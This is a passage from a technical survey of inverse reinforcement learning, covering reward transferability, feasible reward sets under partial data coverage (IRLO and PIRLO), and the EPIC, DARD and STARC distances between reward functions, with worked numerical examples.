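Errors in estimated transition probabilities can easily make a matrix that fails the rank test appear to pass, so Rolland and colleagues give a margin. The matrix's second-smallest singular value, which is zero when the test fails, must exceed the estimation error times √(2 × number of actions) times the larger discount factor. With four actions, an error of 0.01 and 0.9 as the larger discount factor, the threshold is about 0.025.

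Even when the test is passed with room for error in the transitions, errors in the policies remain. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, which have rewards of 1 and 0. In the first environment, the expert's actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action in the zero-reward state raises the probability of staying there by a small amount, β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero.

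If β is 0.01 and λ is 1, the expert takes that action 49.8% of the time, while an expert with the opposite reward would take it 50.2% of the time. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence takes more than 100,000 visits to the state, and until then the reversed reward fits the demonstrations about as well as the true one. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in the rewarding state, it leaves 64% of the time under the reversed reward instead of 34%.

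An angle between the two environments replaces rank, and it measures how differently potential shaping acts in each. If both experts are nearly optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most their suboptimality divided by the product of a constant and the squared sine of half this angle. In grid experiments with winds from different directions, stronger winds gave larger angles, and the learned rewards transferred better.

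The theorem still assumes full coverage, meaning that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. The bound grows with the inverse square of that minimum, so reducing it to a tenth makes the bound a hundred times larger. The other factors increase the bound even more. For two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound multiplies the experts' suboptimality by more than 10¹⁵. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe their conditions as sufficient for the worst case. The theorem shows what transfer depends on, but its bound is too loose to certify a reward.

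### Asking for less than the whole reward

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove that exact transfer to every environment in some range, however narrow, requires identifying the reward up to a constant. Transfer to one particular new environment can require less. Rolland and colleagues show that demonstrations from two experts are enough for transfer to a third environment if and only if observing a third expert there would not narrow down the reward further.

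One test used a grid with wind that the agent can't influence, so the reward is never identifiable. After four experts with different wind patterns, a fifth added nothing, but the learned reward still gave the right policy under a new pattern. Another test modeled a firm's investment decisions with 400 states. The matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 needed for identification, yet the reward still transferred to a much more volatile economy. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities made the reward fully identifiable.

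For a single expert, the 2024 paper guarantees approximate transfer to environments close enough to the original. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly relaxes the goal for games, seeking a reward that preserves the players' best responses rather than seeking the exact reward.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a guarantee that doesn't require the expert to visit every state. For rewards that are linear in a finite set of features, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrated trajectories. The theorem doesn't need the coverage assumption because it weights each error in the reward by how much that error would change the expert's behaviour in the same environment. An error that only shows up in states the expert hardly ever visits therefore counts for almost nothing. This makes the measure suitable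 for imitating the expert in that environment, but not for judging a reward that will be optimised in a different one.

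## Sets of possible rewards when the expert visits few states

A researcher who can't tell which of many rewards an expert is pursuing can report all of them. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function under which the observed expert is optimal. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues proposed estimating this set and choosing a single reward later. This gives the theory a definite target, whereas *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) points out that a method that only has to return one fitting reward can return a reward of zero everywhere.

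Early results assumed that the learner could query a simulator about any state and action, which is impossible with a fixed log of demonstrations. For the simulator setting, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) cite in *Offline Inverse RL* a sample size proportional to H³SA(S + ln(1/δ))/ε², which no method can improve on except by logarithmic factors. Here H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions, ε the error and δ the chance of failure.

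### Where the expert has to be optimal

For a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, every feasible reward has the form

r(s,a) = V(s) − (average V of the next state) − D(s,a).

V can be any number at each state and step. D is zero for actions the expert takes, and zero or more for the others. The formula matches the one for an expert who makes mistakes, except that D replaces the logarithm of the expert's action probability. Using the formula requires knowing which action the expert takes in each state and where every action leads.

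Metelli and colleagues' definition applies to every state, including those the expert never reaches. Suppose a doctor sees an ill patient on day 1 and either gives a drug or waits. The drug always works by day 2. Without it, 30% of patients recover by day 2, and the doctor must either operate on the rest or send them home. This doctor always gives the drug, so the records contain nothing about waiting or about patients who are still ill on day 2. Three rewards might explain the behaviour:

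| Candidate | Drug | Wait | Well on day 2 | Ill, operate | Ill, send home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure at a cost | −2 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Copy the doctor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoid side effects | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the 2021 definition, "cure at a cost" is feasible only if the doctor would operate on a patient who was still ill, and the records can't show whether the doctor would.

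Lazzati and colleagues therefore changed the definition so that a reward is feasible if the expert's expected total from the usual starting point is the highest possible. Under "cure at a cost", the drug earns −2 + 10 = 8, while waiting earns at most 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1, so the reward is feasible whatever the doctor would do with a patient who was still ill. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, in general, the revised definition requires the expert's action to be best only in states the expert visits.

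### Why partial data cannot determine the set

The figure of 5.1 depends on the 30% recovery rate, which the doctor's records don't contain. In a second hospital, 90% of untreated patients might recover. Waiting would then earn 9.3 under "cure at a cost", more than the drug's 8, so that reward would not be feasible there. A doctor who always gives the drug would produce the same records in both hospitals.

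This is the idea behind Lazzati and colleagues' proof that no method can learn the set from such data. Suppose a method could get as close as we like to the true set, with more than a 50% chance of success in each hospital. If we require an error of less than half the distance between the two hospitals' sets, no single estimate can be right for both. But the records have the same distribution in both hospitals, so the method's estimates do too. In the first hospital, the method would therefore have more than a 50% chance of giving an estimate that is right for the first hospital and more than a 50% chance of giving one that is right for the second. That is impossible, because an estimate can't be both, so the two chances can't add up to more than 100%.

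The theorem applies whenever some policy could reach a state that isn't in the log. The theorem holds even if the learner knows what the expert would do in every state, because it still doesn't know the transition probabilities.

### Inner and outer sets

The log does determine two other sets. The inner set contains the rewards feasible under every possible choice of transition probabilities for the missing pairs, and the outer set contains those feasible under at least one. The true feasible set lies between them, and all three are the same under full coverage. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no larger inner set and no smaller outer set can be learned from the same data.

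If the recovery rate without the drug could be anything from 0 to 100%, the three candidates come out as follows:

| Candidate | Drug earns | Waiting earns | In the inner set? | In the outer set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure at a cost | 8 | 3 to 10 | No | Yes |
| Copy the doctor | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid side effects | −1 | 0 to 1 | No | No |

The 2021 definition also has an inner set, but it is nearly useless. If the log misses at least one state at every step, this set contains only rewards that are almost constant. From the second step on, the expert's actions and all actions in unvisited states must earn the same amount within each step, and no other action may earn more. Nobody knows what the expert would do in an unvisited state, so every action there has to be equally good.

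### IRLO and PIRLO

Lazzati and colleagues give two algorithms for estimating the inner and outer sets. The simpler one, IRLO, uses a log of the expert's trajectories and a second log, which may come from other people. The policy behind the second log must sometimes take the expert's action wherever the expert goes. To check a candidate reward, IRLO takes these steps:

1. List the states the expert visits at each step, and the action the expert takes in each.
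2. Estimate the transition probabilities of every state-action pair in the second log.
3. Work backwards from the last step to find the highest and lowest total that each action could lead to. If the second log doesn't contain a pair, assume that it leads to the best possible next state for the high total and the worst for the low one.
4. Put the reward in the inner set if, in every visited state, the expert's action earns at least the highest total of every other action. Put it in the outer set if the expert's action earns at least their lowest totals.

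The check is fast, taking time proportional to HS²A, but it treats the estimated probabilities as exact. Suppose the second log contains 10 patients whose doctors waited, and 3 of them recovered. IRLO calculates a value of 5.1 for waiting and puts "cure at a cost" in the inner set. But a cautious 95% interval based on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any number of records, includes recovery rates as high as 73%. At that rate, waiting would earn 8.1, more than the drug.

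PIRLO, the pessimistic version, repeats the comparison for all transition probabilities statistically compatible with the log. It keeps a reward in the inner set only if the reward passes for all of them, and removes it from the outer set only if it fails for all of them. With the Hoeffding interval for 10 patients, "cure at a cost" would be in the outer set only. With 20 patients and 6 recoveries, the upper end of the interval is 60%, so waiting earns at most 7.2 and the reward moves into the inner set.

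To keep the calculation fast, PIRLO lets the two sides of each comparison use different transition probabilities. This can make the inner set smaller and the outer set larger than necessary, but the guarantee still holds. If the expert's log is large enough to include every state the expert visits, then with probability at least 1 − δ every reward in PIRLO's inner set is feasible and every feasible reward is in its outer set, even if the two sets differ greatly.

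If a candidate reward is in the inner set, the user may conclude that the expert is optimal under it, but it may not be the expert's actual reward or safe to optimise. For example, the zero reward is always in the true inner set, and every policy is optimal under it. If a candidate is only in the outer set, the data can't show whether the expert is optimal under it, and the user needs records of whichever action would settle this, which here is waiting. If a candidate is in neither set, some other policy is better than the expert under it, whatever the missing transitions are. The user can reject that candidate, provided the expert is optimal. If the doctor sometimes makes mistakes, this test may reject the doctor's true reward.

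Lazzati and colleagues tried PIRLO on data from ten people driving in a highway simulator, after reducing each situation to one of 80 states. A reward for copying the driver's own actions was in the inner set for all ten. A more informative reward, which penalised lane changes, a car ahead and a blocked right lane, was in the outer set but not the inner set for six drivers, and in neither set for the other four. The negative of this second reward was in neither set for any driver.

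PIRLO could therefore reject a perverse reward, but the only reward it certified restated the drivers' behaviour. Even that result depended on removing some records that the theory doesn't allow for. The reduction to 80 states also made the drivers look more random than they were, while the theory assumes the expert always takes the same action in the same situation.

### The cost of rare pairs

Both algorithms need data on every pair that the second log's policy ever visits. If a pair appears in one trajectory in a thousand, it takes about 3,000 trajectories to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If there are 100 such pairs, it takes about 7,600 to have the same chance of seeing them all.

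Estimating where the state-action pairs lead takes far more trajectories. Suppose a task has 10 steps, 10 states and 2 actions, and the target is an error of at most 1 on a scale that runs up to 20, with 95% confidence. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term in IRLO's bound is about 8 million trajectories. PIRLO's bound has an extra term proportional to H⁶/p, where H is the number of steps and p is the probability of the rarest pair on the expert's path. If p is 0.001, this term is about 39 billion. These are upper bounds, and Lazzati and colleagues leave open how far a better method could reduce them.

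The rarest pair also determines how much harm an error in the reward can do. Let e be the average error over the logged pairs, added up over the steps and divided by the largest reward. Assume that there is no error outside the log, which the inner and outer sets are designed to ensure. The loss from optimising the wrong reward, measured in the same units, is then at most

2e/p,

where p is now the probability of the rarest pair in the second log. The division by p allows for the case where all the error falls on that pair. With e = 0.01 and p = 0.001, the bound is 20. In a task with 10 steps, no loss can be larger than that, so the bound says nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the error would have to be below 0.0005.

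A user can treat pairs below some minimum probability as if they were missing from the log. The sample size needed then depends on that minimum instead of on the rarest pair, but the inner set may shrink and the outer set may grow. The minimum can't be higher than the probability of any pair on the expert's path.

### Data from the expert alone

In many applications, the only data is a log of the expert's own behavior. Lazzati and colleagues prove that with only this data, if the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the inner set contains only rewards under which that action immediately earns at least as much as any other.

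In the doctor example, nobody has recorded what happens after waiting, so waiting might always lead to the best possible state on day 2. A reward in the inner set has to favour the drug even in that case. Since the drug can't lead to a better state, its immediate reward must be at least as high as that of waiting. "Cure at a cost" gives the drug −2 and waiting 0, so it can't be in the inner set, even though it is the most natural explanation of the doctor's behaviour.

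This rules out every explanation in which the expert accepts less reward now for more later. Lazzati and colleagues observe that it brings inverse reinforcement learning closer to plain imitation, with the same limitations. The restriction disappears for any action whose consequences are known and differ from those of the expert's action. In the example, with records of enough untreated patients, "cure at a cost" would be in the inner set even if the doctor changed nothing.

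### Scoring how badly a reward fits

The feasible set treats all rewards outside it as equally wrong. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, give the example of an expert who eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another differs only in giving the muffin 0. Neither is feasible, because both make cake the best choice, but the first is nearly right. They propose scoring each reward by the best possible return minus the expert's return, both measured under that reward, which gives 0.01 and 1 here. The user then accepts any reward that scores below a chosen limit.

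A graded score also helps when there are many states. Suppose a one-step task has a million equally likely starting states. Action 1 has the same unknown reward θ, between −1 and 1, in every state, and action 2 has reward 0. If the expert always picks action 1, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert picks action 2 in one state, only θ = 0 is feasible. Estimating the feasible set therefore requires observing the expert in every state, even though the reward has only one unknown number. Switching to action 2 in one state raises the shortfall for θ = 1 only from zero to one millionth.

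However, the score is an average, so a reward that misjudges the expert's choice in a rare but important situation can still score well. The score also depends on scale. Dividing all rewards by ten divides the shortfall by ten, and the zero reward again fits perfectly.

With partial coverage, the score is known only to within a range. In the doctor example, the shortfall is between 0 and 2 for "cure at a cost", depending on the unknown recovery rate, and between 1 and 2 for "avoid side effects". Lazzati and colleagues define robust versions of the score for such cases. Their guarantee for fixed data still requires a number of trajectories inversely proportional to the smallest visit probability, and they leave fixed data with very many states to future work.

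### Building the missing data into the reward

Zhao and colleagues keep the requirement that the expert be optimal in every state, and look for rewards that are safe to optimise. Their method takes the formula for a feasible reward, fills in the estimated transition probabilities and subtracts a penalty that grows as records become scarcer. With high probability, the learned reward is nowhere higher than the feasible reward with the same V and D. The argument for pessimism in learning a policy from fixed data then applies. Because the learned reward never overestimates the feasible one, the policy that optimises it loses little under the feasible reward, provided the learned reward is accurate along the best policy's path.

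The theorem assumes a form of single-policy concentrability instead of full coverage. The sum of one evaluation policy's density ratios over all pairs and steps, divided by the number of steps times the number of states, must be at most C\*. The number of trajectories needed to learn the whole set is then proportional to H⁴S²C\*/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The data must still include every pair the evaluation policy visits, because otherwise the sum is infinite.

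Lazzati and colleagues object that under partial coverage this method may produce rewards that make the expert only approximately optimal. They add that a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others would make the expert exactly optimal without assuming partial coverage. Both points are right, but the two approaches serve different purposes. PIRLO tests a reward that someone proposes, while Zhao and colleagues construct one that an optimiser can use in the same environment. However, the constructed reward reflects gaps in the learner's knowledge as well as the expert's aims. A low reward for waiting may only mean that nobody recorded it, which would mislead anyone who used the reward at another hospital.

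Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, keep the penalty separate from the reward. They first fit a *world model*, which predicts the next state, to a log of transitions. In this model, they optimise a policy to maximise a candidate reward plus an entropy bonus, minus a penalty where the model is uncertain. They search for a reward whose resulting policy makes the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible.

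Their analysis shows that an error in the world model at a given state-action pair matters only in proportion to how often the expert visits that pair. The expert they assume gives every action some probability, so its data formally covers every pair it can reach. But pairs it hardly ever visits add almost nothing to the error.

The experiments support the view that coverage near the expert's path matters. With 5,000 expert demonstrations and a world model trained on medium-quality runs, a simulated running robot scored 7,641. When the world model's data also included expert runs, it scored 11,231, close to the expert's 12,175. The theorem bounds the difference between the learned policy and the expert's policy in states the expert visits. Zeng and colleagues describe this result as recovering the reward, but it doesn't limit errors in the reward in other states, which a policy optimised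 without the penalty could reach.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

These problems are harder to avoid if no expert is optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume instead that each demonstrator has a declared limit on how far their return falls short of the best possible return. They keep every reward consistent with all the limits. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

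A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if their declared limit is below α/m, where α is the share of time they spend on pairs that nobody visited before, and m is the number of pairs already visited. If rewards are scaled to be non-negative and add up to 1, one possible reward is spread evenly over the m visited pairs. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under this reward, but the new one falls short by α/m, so a limit below α/m rules it out. With 50 visited pairs and 20% of the new demonstrator's time spent elsewhere, the set is certain to shrink if the limit is below 0.004.

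Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards are close to the right ones if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal. They prove the same when nobody is close to optimal, provided that every seriously wrong reward breaks some demonstrator's limit. This second result needs nearly exact limits, because a limit that is too loose excludes little and one that is too strict can exclude the true reward.

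One experiment used a grid with 20 shortcuts and demonstrators who each knew only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the best policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method that fits one reward to all the demonstrations, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

The definition of the set still leaves room for rewards that make unvisited actions look as good as visited ones. Kim and colleagues therefore offer an optional margin. Each reward in the set must come with a value for every state, and for any pair that no demonstrator visited, the state's value must exceed the pair's reward plus the discounted value of the next state by at least a chosen amount, δ. They prove that under any remaining reward, a policy's shortfall is at least

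δ × (share of time on unvisited pairs) − (smallest declared limit).

If δ = 0.05 and the smallest limit is 0.005, a policy that spends 30% of its time on unvisited pairs falls short by at least 0.01, so an optimiser would avoid it.

This result assumes known transition probabilities for every pair, including the unvisited ones. Kim and colleagues' version for fixed data checks only logged pairs, so the result doesn't carry over to it directly. The margin also assumes that unvisited actions are worse, which the demonstrations can't show. If the best policy in the example spends 30% of its time on unvisited pairs, the margin excludes the true reward.

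## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Many results in reward learning show that a learned reward is close to the true one, so their meaning depends on how the researcher measures closeness. Three measures proposed since 2020, called EPIC, DARD and STARC, are designed to be small only when optimising one reward also does well on the other. All three require the researcher to choose weights, and that choice reintroduces the coverage assumption.

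The usual alternative is to train a policy on the learned reward and score it by the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), who introduced EPIC in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this is slow and tests the reward in only one environment. In one of their examples, an agent walks across a grid beside a cliff. Two reward functions lead to the same route if every step goes where the agent intends, but if the agent sometimes slips, only one of them makes a detour worthwhile. Training without slips would make the rewards look equivalent, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

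### Why subtracting rewards misleads

The example of the machine that is either good or worn shows why subtracting one reward function from another doesn't measure how differently they rank policies. The rewards are 1 for keeping a good machine, −0.5 for replacing a good one, 0.2 for keeping a worn one and −0.5 for replacing a worn one. Potential shaping with a score of 2 for a worn machine doesn't change how these rewards rank policies, but the root-mean-square difference between the original and shaped rewards over the four choices is 1.1. If we divide the original rewards by 100, the result and its negative rank policies in opposite orders, but the difference between them is 0.012.

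EPIC, DARD and STARC therefore all remove harmless differences first, then rescale the rewards to a common size, and only then compare them.

### How EPIC works

EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It treats a reward as a function of a *transition*, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. The user chooses weights for states and for actions. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s, with the action and the next state drawn at random from these weights, and let M be the average of m over all states. The calculation has three steps:

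1. Replace each reward R(s,a,s′) with R(s,a,s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM. This cancels any potential shaping.
2. Compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a weighted set of transitions. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward changes nothing.
3. Convert the correlation into a distance, D = √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for a perfect correlation, 0.71 for none and 1 for a perfect negative one.

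With equal weights, the original machine rewards have m = 0.25 for a good machine, m = −0.15 for a worn one and M = 0.05. Keeping a good machine that then wears out earns 1, which step 1 adjusts to 1 + 0.9 × (−0.15) − 0.25 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.57. Shaping raises the reward for that transition to 2.8, but it also changes the averages to 1.15, −1.25 and −0.05, so the adjusted reward is still 0.57.

The cancellation works because the next state has the same distribution whatever the current state and action are. The averages must therefore include impossible transitions, such as keeping a worn machine and finding it good. Three of the machine's eight transitions are impossible.

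A state with no weight has no effect on the distance. In the three-action example, if C has no weight, EPIC gives a distance of zero whatever value the learned reward assigns to C.

### The density ratio in EPIC's bound

Gleave and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for the learned reward, its regret under the true reward R is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward under the weights. K is the coverage assumption. At every time step, neither the policy that is optimal for the true reward nor the one that is optimal for the learned reward may make any transition more than K times as often as it occurs under the weights. K is therefore a largest density ratio for two policies, computed separately at each time step.

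The proof is another version of the argument in the first section:

1. Shift and rescale both adjusted rewards so that they have mean 0 and variance 1. Their average difference under the weights is then at most 2D.
2. Under either policy, the average difference at any time step is at most K times larger. Adding up over time and over the two policies gives a regret of at most 4KD/(1 − γ) in rescaled units.
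3. Undoing the rescaling multiplies this by the size of the adjusted true reward, which is at most 4‖R‖.

Nobody knows the two optimal policies in advance, and one of them depends on the learned reward's mistakes, so a cautious user might weight all transitions equally. With 32 states and 4 actions there are 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 transitions, so K could be as high as 4,096. At a discount factor of 0.95, the bound is about 1.3 million × ‖R‖ × D. To guarantee a regret no larger than ‖R‖, the distance D would have to be below about 0.0000008. The best learned reward in Gleave and colleagues' maze experiments had a distance of 0.026.

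They advise leaving out impossible transitions, which makes K smaller. But Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that some of the theory fails unless the comparison uses the same independent weights as the averages, and independent weights always include impossible transitions. Stopping the proof before its last inequality avoids this problem. It shows that, for any weights in the comparison step, the regret is at most 4KσD/(1 − γ), where σ is the standard deviation of the adjusted true reward. If every action in the 32-state environment has one certain outcome, only 128 transitions are possible, and weighting them equally gives a K of at most 128. Guaranteeing a regret of at most σ then requires a distance below about 0.0001, which is still far smaller than the distance of any learned reward in the maze experiments.

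### Relevance or safety

With one state and no future, EPIC's first step just subtracts a constant, so the distance depends only on the correlation. The table compares the true rewards of A, B and C with the two faulty reward models from the first section. One model overrates C, and the other swaps the scores of A and B.

| | C overrated | A and B swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Distance with data weights (90%, 9.9%, 0.1%) | 0.23 | 0.95 |
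| Distance with equal weights | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| True reward after best-of-10 sampling | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| True reward after full optimisation | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The two sets of weights rank the models in opposite orders, and each order is right for a different use. The model that overrates C does better under best-of-10 sampling, which rarely finds C, but much worse under full optimisation, which always finds it. These results match the rankings under data weights and equal weights respectively. Data weights are relevant to a policy that stays near the data, while equal weights are safer if nobody knows how far the policy will move from it.

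Equal weights become less safe as the number of options grows. Suppose there are also 997 gibberish replies, for which the true reward and the model's reward are both 0. With equal weights on all 1,000 replies, the distance for the model that overrates C falls from 0.92 to 0.34, because the two rewards now agree on almost every reply. Optimisation still picks C and loses 0.7. The bound accounts for this, since K has risen from 3 to 1,000, but anyone who looked only at the distance would think the reward model had improved.

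Gleave and colleagues tested the effect of weights in a simulated maze, where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. They trained reward models by several methods and also designed a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward almost everywhere but is higher near a "mirage" on the far side of the wall than at the goal. They took the weights from the transitions made by different policies. The table gives each reward's distance from the true one and the average true return of policies trained on it. Policies trained on the true reward scored −5.2.

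| Source of weights | Learned from reward labels | Learned from preferences | Learned from demonstrations | Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.036 | 0.069 | 0.776 | 0.017 |
| Expert policy | 0.034 | 0.100 | 0.930 | 0.00005 |
| Mixture of both | 0.026 | 0.057 | 0.894 | 0.397 |
| Random policy confined to a small square | 0.705 | 0.463 | 0.558 | 0.00003 |
| True return after training | −5.5 | −5.6 | −30.7 | −30.4 |

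The demonstrations column is for a reward that depends on both state and action. The first three sources of weights all rank the three learned rewards in the same order as the training results. But with weights from the random or the expert policy, Mirage looks better than all three. Only weights from the mixture reveal the problem with Mirage, because the expert's moves take the agent around the wall and the random moves then take it away from the goal.

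The confined policy never reaches the goal, and its weights cause errors in both directions. They make the reward learned from labels look worse than the one learned from demonstrations, though it is far better, and they make Mirage look almost perfect.

Gleave and colleagues sensibly recommend spreading the weight broadly over plausible transitions. But they could tell that their mixture had worked because they already knew where the mirage was. A developer looking for an unknown fault can't check the weights this way.

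### DARD and impossible transitions

EPIC's averages are harmless if someone wrote down the reward for every transition, but nobody trains a learned reward on transitions that never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The learned reward for this transition could be almost anything, yet EPIC uses such rewards to adjust all the others.

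Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, uses a model of the environment to choose the next states. It replaces R(s,a,s′) with

R(s,a,s′) + average of [γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)],

where A is a random action, S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ is a state that could follow s′. Potential shaping still cancels. The correlation and the final distance are the same as in EPIC. The weights have to include all actions and all reachable states, but not states that are out of reach.

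The last term can still involve impossible transitions. Suppose an agent on a line moves at most one unit at a time and has just gone from 1 to 2. S′ could then be 0 and S″ could be 3, but the agent can't go from 0 to 3 in one move. That transition is still much closer to a real move than a jump between two random points. Wulfe and colleagues report that, for learned rewards, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies much better than EPIC did in simulations of multi-agent navigation and a robot arm.

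A drawback of DARD is that it describes only one environment. EPIC includes impossible transitions partly because they may become possible later, for example if a robot gets a new motor. Wulfe and colleagues recommend DARD when the environment is unlikely to change much between training and use.

Skalse and colleagues object that DARD has no proven regret bound, and that its adjusted reward is not a shaped version of the original, so the two may rank policies differently. They also describe an environment with three states that always follow one another in a fixed cycle. Two rewards are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones, yet DARD gives them a positive distance. This last objection depends on which transitions are compared. Skalse and colleagues draw each transition's two states independently, while Wulfe and colleagues' definition lets the user compare only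 transitions that can occur, and on those both rewards are zero.

### How STARC works

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between reward functions in a fixed environment. These distances are unaffected by potential shaping. They are also unaffected by how an action's reward is split between its possible outcomes, the other ambiguity from the section on demonstrations, because only the average over outcomes affects a policy's return.

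One way to remove both is to choose any fixed policy and compute its value V in each state under the reward in question. Each reward then becomes

average over next states of [R(s,a,s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)].

This is the gain from taking action a once and then following the fixed policy, compared with following it from the start. A convenient fixed policy here is to replace the machine every period. Its value under the original rewards is −5 in both states, while shaping leaves it at −5 for a good machine and lowers it to −7 for a worn one.

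| Choice | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep good | 1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Replace good | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Keep worn | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Replace worn | −0.5 | −2.5 | 0 |

The adjusted rewards are identical, so the STARC distance is zero. EPIC with equal weights gives a distance of 0.23 between the original and shaped columns, because the shaped column averages over outcomes and EPIC doesn't account for how likely each outcome is.

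The next step divides each adjusted reward by its *norm*, a measure of size that is zero only if the reward is zero everywhere. The last step measures the difference between the results, usually with another norm. If both norms are root-mean-square, the distance ranges from 0 to 2, and with one state it is exactly twice the EPIC distance.

STARC's coverage assumption follows from the definition of a norm. A weighted average that gives no weight to some reachable state-action pair is not a norm, because it would be zero for a reward that is nonzero only there. So every reachable pair needs positive weight, however small. The theory assumes the environment has no unreachable states, and Skalse and colleagues suggest deleting any that exist.

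### The criticism of EPIC

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC can be close to zero for two rewards that disagree completely in a given environment. In the machine example from the section on demonstrations, we changed the reward for keeping a good machine from 1 to −98 if the machine stayed good and 100 if it wore out. The average is still 1 because the two outcomes are equally likely. If we negate all the original rewards and then make the same kind of change, keeping a good machine earns −100 if it stays good and 98 if it wears out, for an average of −1. These two changed rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, but with equal weights, the EPIC distance between them is 0.012.

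This is consistent with EPIC's bound, because ‖R‖ is now about 50, which puts the bound far above any possible regret. Skalse and colleagues argue that a useful bound should compare the loss with the range of returns that policies can achieve. EPIC's bound compares it with the size of the rewards, which can be very large even when the range of returns is small.

EPIC's answer makes more sense if the environment might change. If the chance of wear rose from 50% to 60%, keeping a good machine would earn an average of 20.8 under the first reward and 18.8 under the second, and both rewards would favour keeping it. EPIC measures similarity across environments and STARC measures it in one, so a user should first decide whether the claim is about one environment or several.

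The EPIC distance between two rewards can also be positive when they rank policies identically in every environment, so it cannot give a lower bound on regret. Gleave and colleagues had already observed that no distance can give such a bound for arbitrary environments, because regret is always zero in an environment where actions have no effect.

### STARC's two bounds

With the environment fixed, Skalse and colleagues prove bounds in both directions. Take any two policies such that the learned reward rates the second at least as high as the first. Switching from the first to the second then loses at most

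U × (range of true returns) × (STARC distance).

For some pair of this kind, the loss is also at least L × (range of true returns) × (STARC distance). U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment and the norms but not on the rewards. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the STARC distance is small. Unlike EPIC's bound, the upper bound covers any two policies, so it applies to a partly trained policy as well as an optimal one.

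In the proof of the lower bound, each reward is treated as a direction in the space of occupancy measures. Policies' occupancy measures fill a solid region of that space, so the region contains a small ball. Some pair of opposite points on the ball's surface have the same value under the learned reward. The wider the angle between the learned and true rewards, the more the true reward differs between those points. L is proportional to the ball's diameter, which can be tiny if some states are hard to reach.

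It follows that any two distances with both kinds of bound agree up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues consider this essentially a complete answer to the question of how to measure the distance between rewards. But the constants can be large enough to reverse a comparison. In the three-action example, data weights and equal weights both give valid STARC distances:

| | C overrated | A and B swapped |
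|---|---|---|
| STARC distance with data weights | 0.46 | 1.91 |
| STARC distance with equal weights | 1.84 | 0.55 |
| Worst-case loss, as a share of the range of returns | 100% | 49% |

Both versions satisfy the theorems, but only the second puts the more dangerous model further away.

The constant U accounts for the difference. Part of U comes from the fact that any two norms on a finite space are within a constant factor of each other, and the theorem doesn't state that factor's value. The model that overrates C has a worst-case loss of 100% however rare C is, but its distance shrinks with the square root of C's weight, so U must grow as C gets rarer. At a weight of 0.001, U must be at least 2.2. At one in a million, the distance is about 0.015, so U must be at least 67, and at one in a trillion it must be at least 67,000. U is the unnamed constant from the earlier table of clauses, and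 here it contains the density ratio.

Equal weights don't always keep U small, because U also has to account for the ratio between a reward's norm and the range of returns. A large reward in a state that policies can rarely reach counts fully toward the norm but barely affects any return.

### Tests of the three distances

Skalse and colleagues tested how well 223 measures predict regret, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. For each pair, they found the optimal policy for each reward, measured its regret under the other reward as a share of the range of returns, and averaged the two results. The table gives correlations with this regret, first with root-mean-square norms for both rescaling and comparison, then with the best norms they tried.

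| Adjustment | Root-mean-square norms | Best norms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| STARC | 0.856 | 0.873 |

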